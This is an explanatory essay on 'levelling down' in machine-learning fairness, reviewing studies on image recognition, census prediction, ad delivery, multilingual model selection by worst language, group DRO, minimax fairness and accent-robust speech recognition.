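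Stronger evidence comes from image recognition. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested several fairness methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, with groups labelled "male" and "not male". The existing methods narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that was already worse off.

Their explanation is that large models fit their training photos almost perfectly, so the error gap on the training data is close to zero and a method that enforces equality there has little to correct. Such methods can still shrink the gap on new photos by making the model worse overall.

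Zietlow and colleagues instead generated extra training images for the group with the highest error. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.6% overall and from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-served group. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so an auditor looking only at that gap would have rejected the more accurate model. The gains are small, and in the main experiments their approach lowered true positive rates. With four groups and the full training set, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points, which is a trade-off rather than levelling down.

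A common way to enforce equalized odds is to set a different decision threshold for each group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested this on four prediction tasks using US census surveys. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. The thresholds have to give every group true and false positive rates that the hardest-to-predict group can also reach, so predictions for the other groups get worse.

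An accuracy check would catch nearly all of this damage. When the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap, overall accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the unadjusted model's in only 1.7% of cases. An auditor who refused to accept a larger loss would almost never recommend the method.

Levelling down also happens in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced disparities by the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for the number of people reached.

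But these methods do help worse-off groups on some kinds of data. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks that use tables of personal records to predict outcomes such as income or credit risk. Depending on the method, the worse-off groups' rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the better-off groups' rate fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%.

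The losses weren't always necessary even there. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method only to the worse-off groups, those groups still gained, the others were unaffected, and overall accuracy was comparable. The share of people who received a favourable decision rose by only 0.01 on average. That increase matters little if the decision grants a low-cost service, but more if the number of places is fixed.

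### Choosing a model by its worst language

Developers can avoid levelling down by changing how they choose models, without changing how they train them. Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers comparing multilingual models usually preferred one that was at least as good as the others in every language, and otherwise chose the one with the highest average without giving a reason.

They recalculated published results for four models on nine tasks. XLM-R had the highest average on all nine, but on three tasks another model, MMTE, did better in its worst language:

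| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, worst language | MMTE, average | MMTE, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Question answering | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The argument for MMTE is very strong in the top row, where it lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the worst language by 27. In the bottom row, it lowers the average by 7 points to improve performance in one language from useless to nearly useless. MMTE is the better choice in both rows under the worst-language rule.

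Choudhury and Deshpande argue for the rule without relying on sympathy for the worst-off. A utilitarian who wants a weighted average has to choose weights, and the right weights may change as use of the system changes. If nothing is known about them, the cautious choice is the model whose weighted average is highest under its least favourable weights. Those weights put everything on the model's lowest score, so the cautious utilitarian and the Rawlsian choose the same model. The argument weakens if the evaluator knows roughly how many people will use each language.

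One recommendation for two models that tie on their worst language is to compare their second-worst languages, then their third-worst, and so on. Another is to examine outliers before applying any rule, since a language may score very low because its test set is unreliable.

### Training for the worst group

A developer can also build concern for the worst-served group into training. Models normally learn by reducing the average *loss*, a number that is larger when predictions are worse, so large groups dominate. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) reduces the loss of the worst group instead:

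minimise over models: maximum over weights q of Σ q_g × L_g

L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. After each batch of examples, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × L_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If three groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, one step with η = 1 raises the last group's weight from 33% to 46%.

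*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists recent uses of the method, including choosing the mixture of text for training language models and teaching them to follow the preferences of different groups of people.

*Minimax group fairness* has the same goal and comes from research on fairness. According to *M2FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025), Diana and colleagues set it up as a game in which one player trains a model and the other gives more weight to the groups the model serves badly. Martinez and colleagues search for the group weights that lead to the solution.

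Pereira and colleagues restate a result by Martinez and colleagues, called *no unnecessary harm*, that every group does at least as well under a minimax model as under any model that gives all groups equal scores. For example, if the highest achievable worst-group score is 72, a model with equal scores can give each group at most 72, while the minimax model gives each group at least 72.

However, a model that scores 72 for all four groups would also be a minimax solution, even though system B has the same worst-group score and does better for the other three. The *Pareto-efficient* form of minimax fairness rules out such a model by accepting only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse.

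Pereira and colleagues' method adds the worst group's loss to the average loss, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. They built it into gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On Brazilian exam results, with eight groups defined by race and gender, the worst group's true positive rate reached nearly 75% during training, compared with at most 50% for ordinary boosting. Their method took about two to four times as long as ordinary boosting, while earlier minimax methods took 11 to 42 times as long.

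Giving the worst group nearly all the weight (λ near 1) sometimes made results worse on small datasets, because each new tree learned from only a few people. In an experiment on predicting exam scores, choosing settings with more emphasis on the worst group raised that group's error on new data. When the goal was a high approval rate in every group, the method sometimes produced a model that approved everyone, so a worst-group score is only as useful as the metric it is based on.

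### Fine-tuning for 26 accents

The clearest test in speech recognition is by Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*. They adapted Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a speech and translation model from Meta, to 40 hours of conversations in 26 accents of English. They compared ordinary training, group DRO, and a combined objective that adds group DRO and two other techniques to ordinary training. Each cell shows the macro-average WER and then the max-min gap:

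| Training | Whisper Large | Seamless Large | Seamless Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 58.3 / 114.0 | 65.3 / 52.7 | 67.2 / 42.5 |
| Ordinary training | 26.7 / 30.1 | 29.4 / 43.3 | 40.5 / 50.8 |
| Group DRO alone | 33.3 / 37.6 | 28.1 / 36.0 | 26.8 / 38.2 |
| Combined objective | 24.1 / 30.8 | 27.1 / 37.6 | 29.0 / 29.0 |

With the combined objective, Whisper Large has the best average, 4.9 points better than Seamless Medium's, and Seamless Medium has the smallest gap, 1.8 points smaller than Whisper's. This favours Whisper unless equality gets a lot of weight. A Rawlsian would want each model's WER for its worst accent, which can't be calculated from the average and the gap.

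Ordinary training of Seamless Medium cut its average WER by 27 points and widened its gap by 8. That training made the system less fair if fairness is measured only by the gap.

Group DRO alone beat ordinary training on the average and the gap for both sizes of Seamless. For Whisper, it had a worse average at all five sizes and a smaller gap at only one. Training for the worst accent therefore doesn't reliably shrink the gap, even though that is the metric closest to its purpose. One likely reason is that group DRO optimizes the training loss, while the evaluation measures WER on new recordings.

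### When one group is noisy or hard

A single group can dominate this kind of training. Suppose one group's recordings are so noisy that no system could get below a WER of 40%, while another group has a WER of 35% that better training could cut to 10%. A method that optimizes only the worst group's WER doesn't target the second group's errors, and may focus entirely on errors that no system can fix.

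Mislabelled or corrupted examples cause similar trouble because they have high losses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling* describes DORO, a remedy that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. *Contextures* (2025) reports that DORO consistently beat the plain method on both average and worst-group accuracy. But the discarded examples may come from the people the system serves worst. Removing speakers with extreme error rates from a test carries the same risk.

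Small groups add a further difficulty. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) shows that the group with the least data limits the theoretical guarantees for group DRO. Developers also need examples from that group to choose between finished models. *Contextures* selected models by worst-group accuracy on held-out data and describes the choice as extremely hard without that information.

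Mixing the worst group's loss with the average, as Pereira and colleagues do, means the other groups' losses still count. Another option is to compare each group's result with the best achievable for that group, much as Blasi and colleagues do for languages. In the example above, the noisy group would be at its limit and the other group 25 points short of its own. This comparison requires a good estimate of what is achievable, and a group that developers have neglected for years can easily be mistaken for one that is inherently hard.

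Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more data for whichever group has the highest error, then testing again. If the error falls, the group lacked data rather than being inherently hard to predict. Unlike equalising error rates, this doesn't require making the system worse for anyone.
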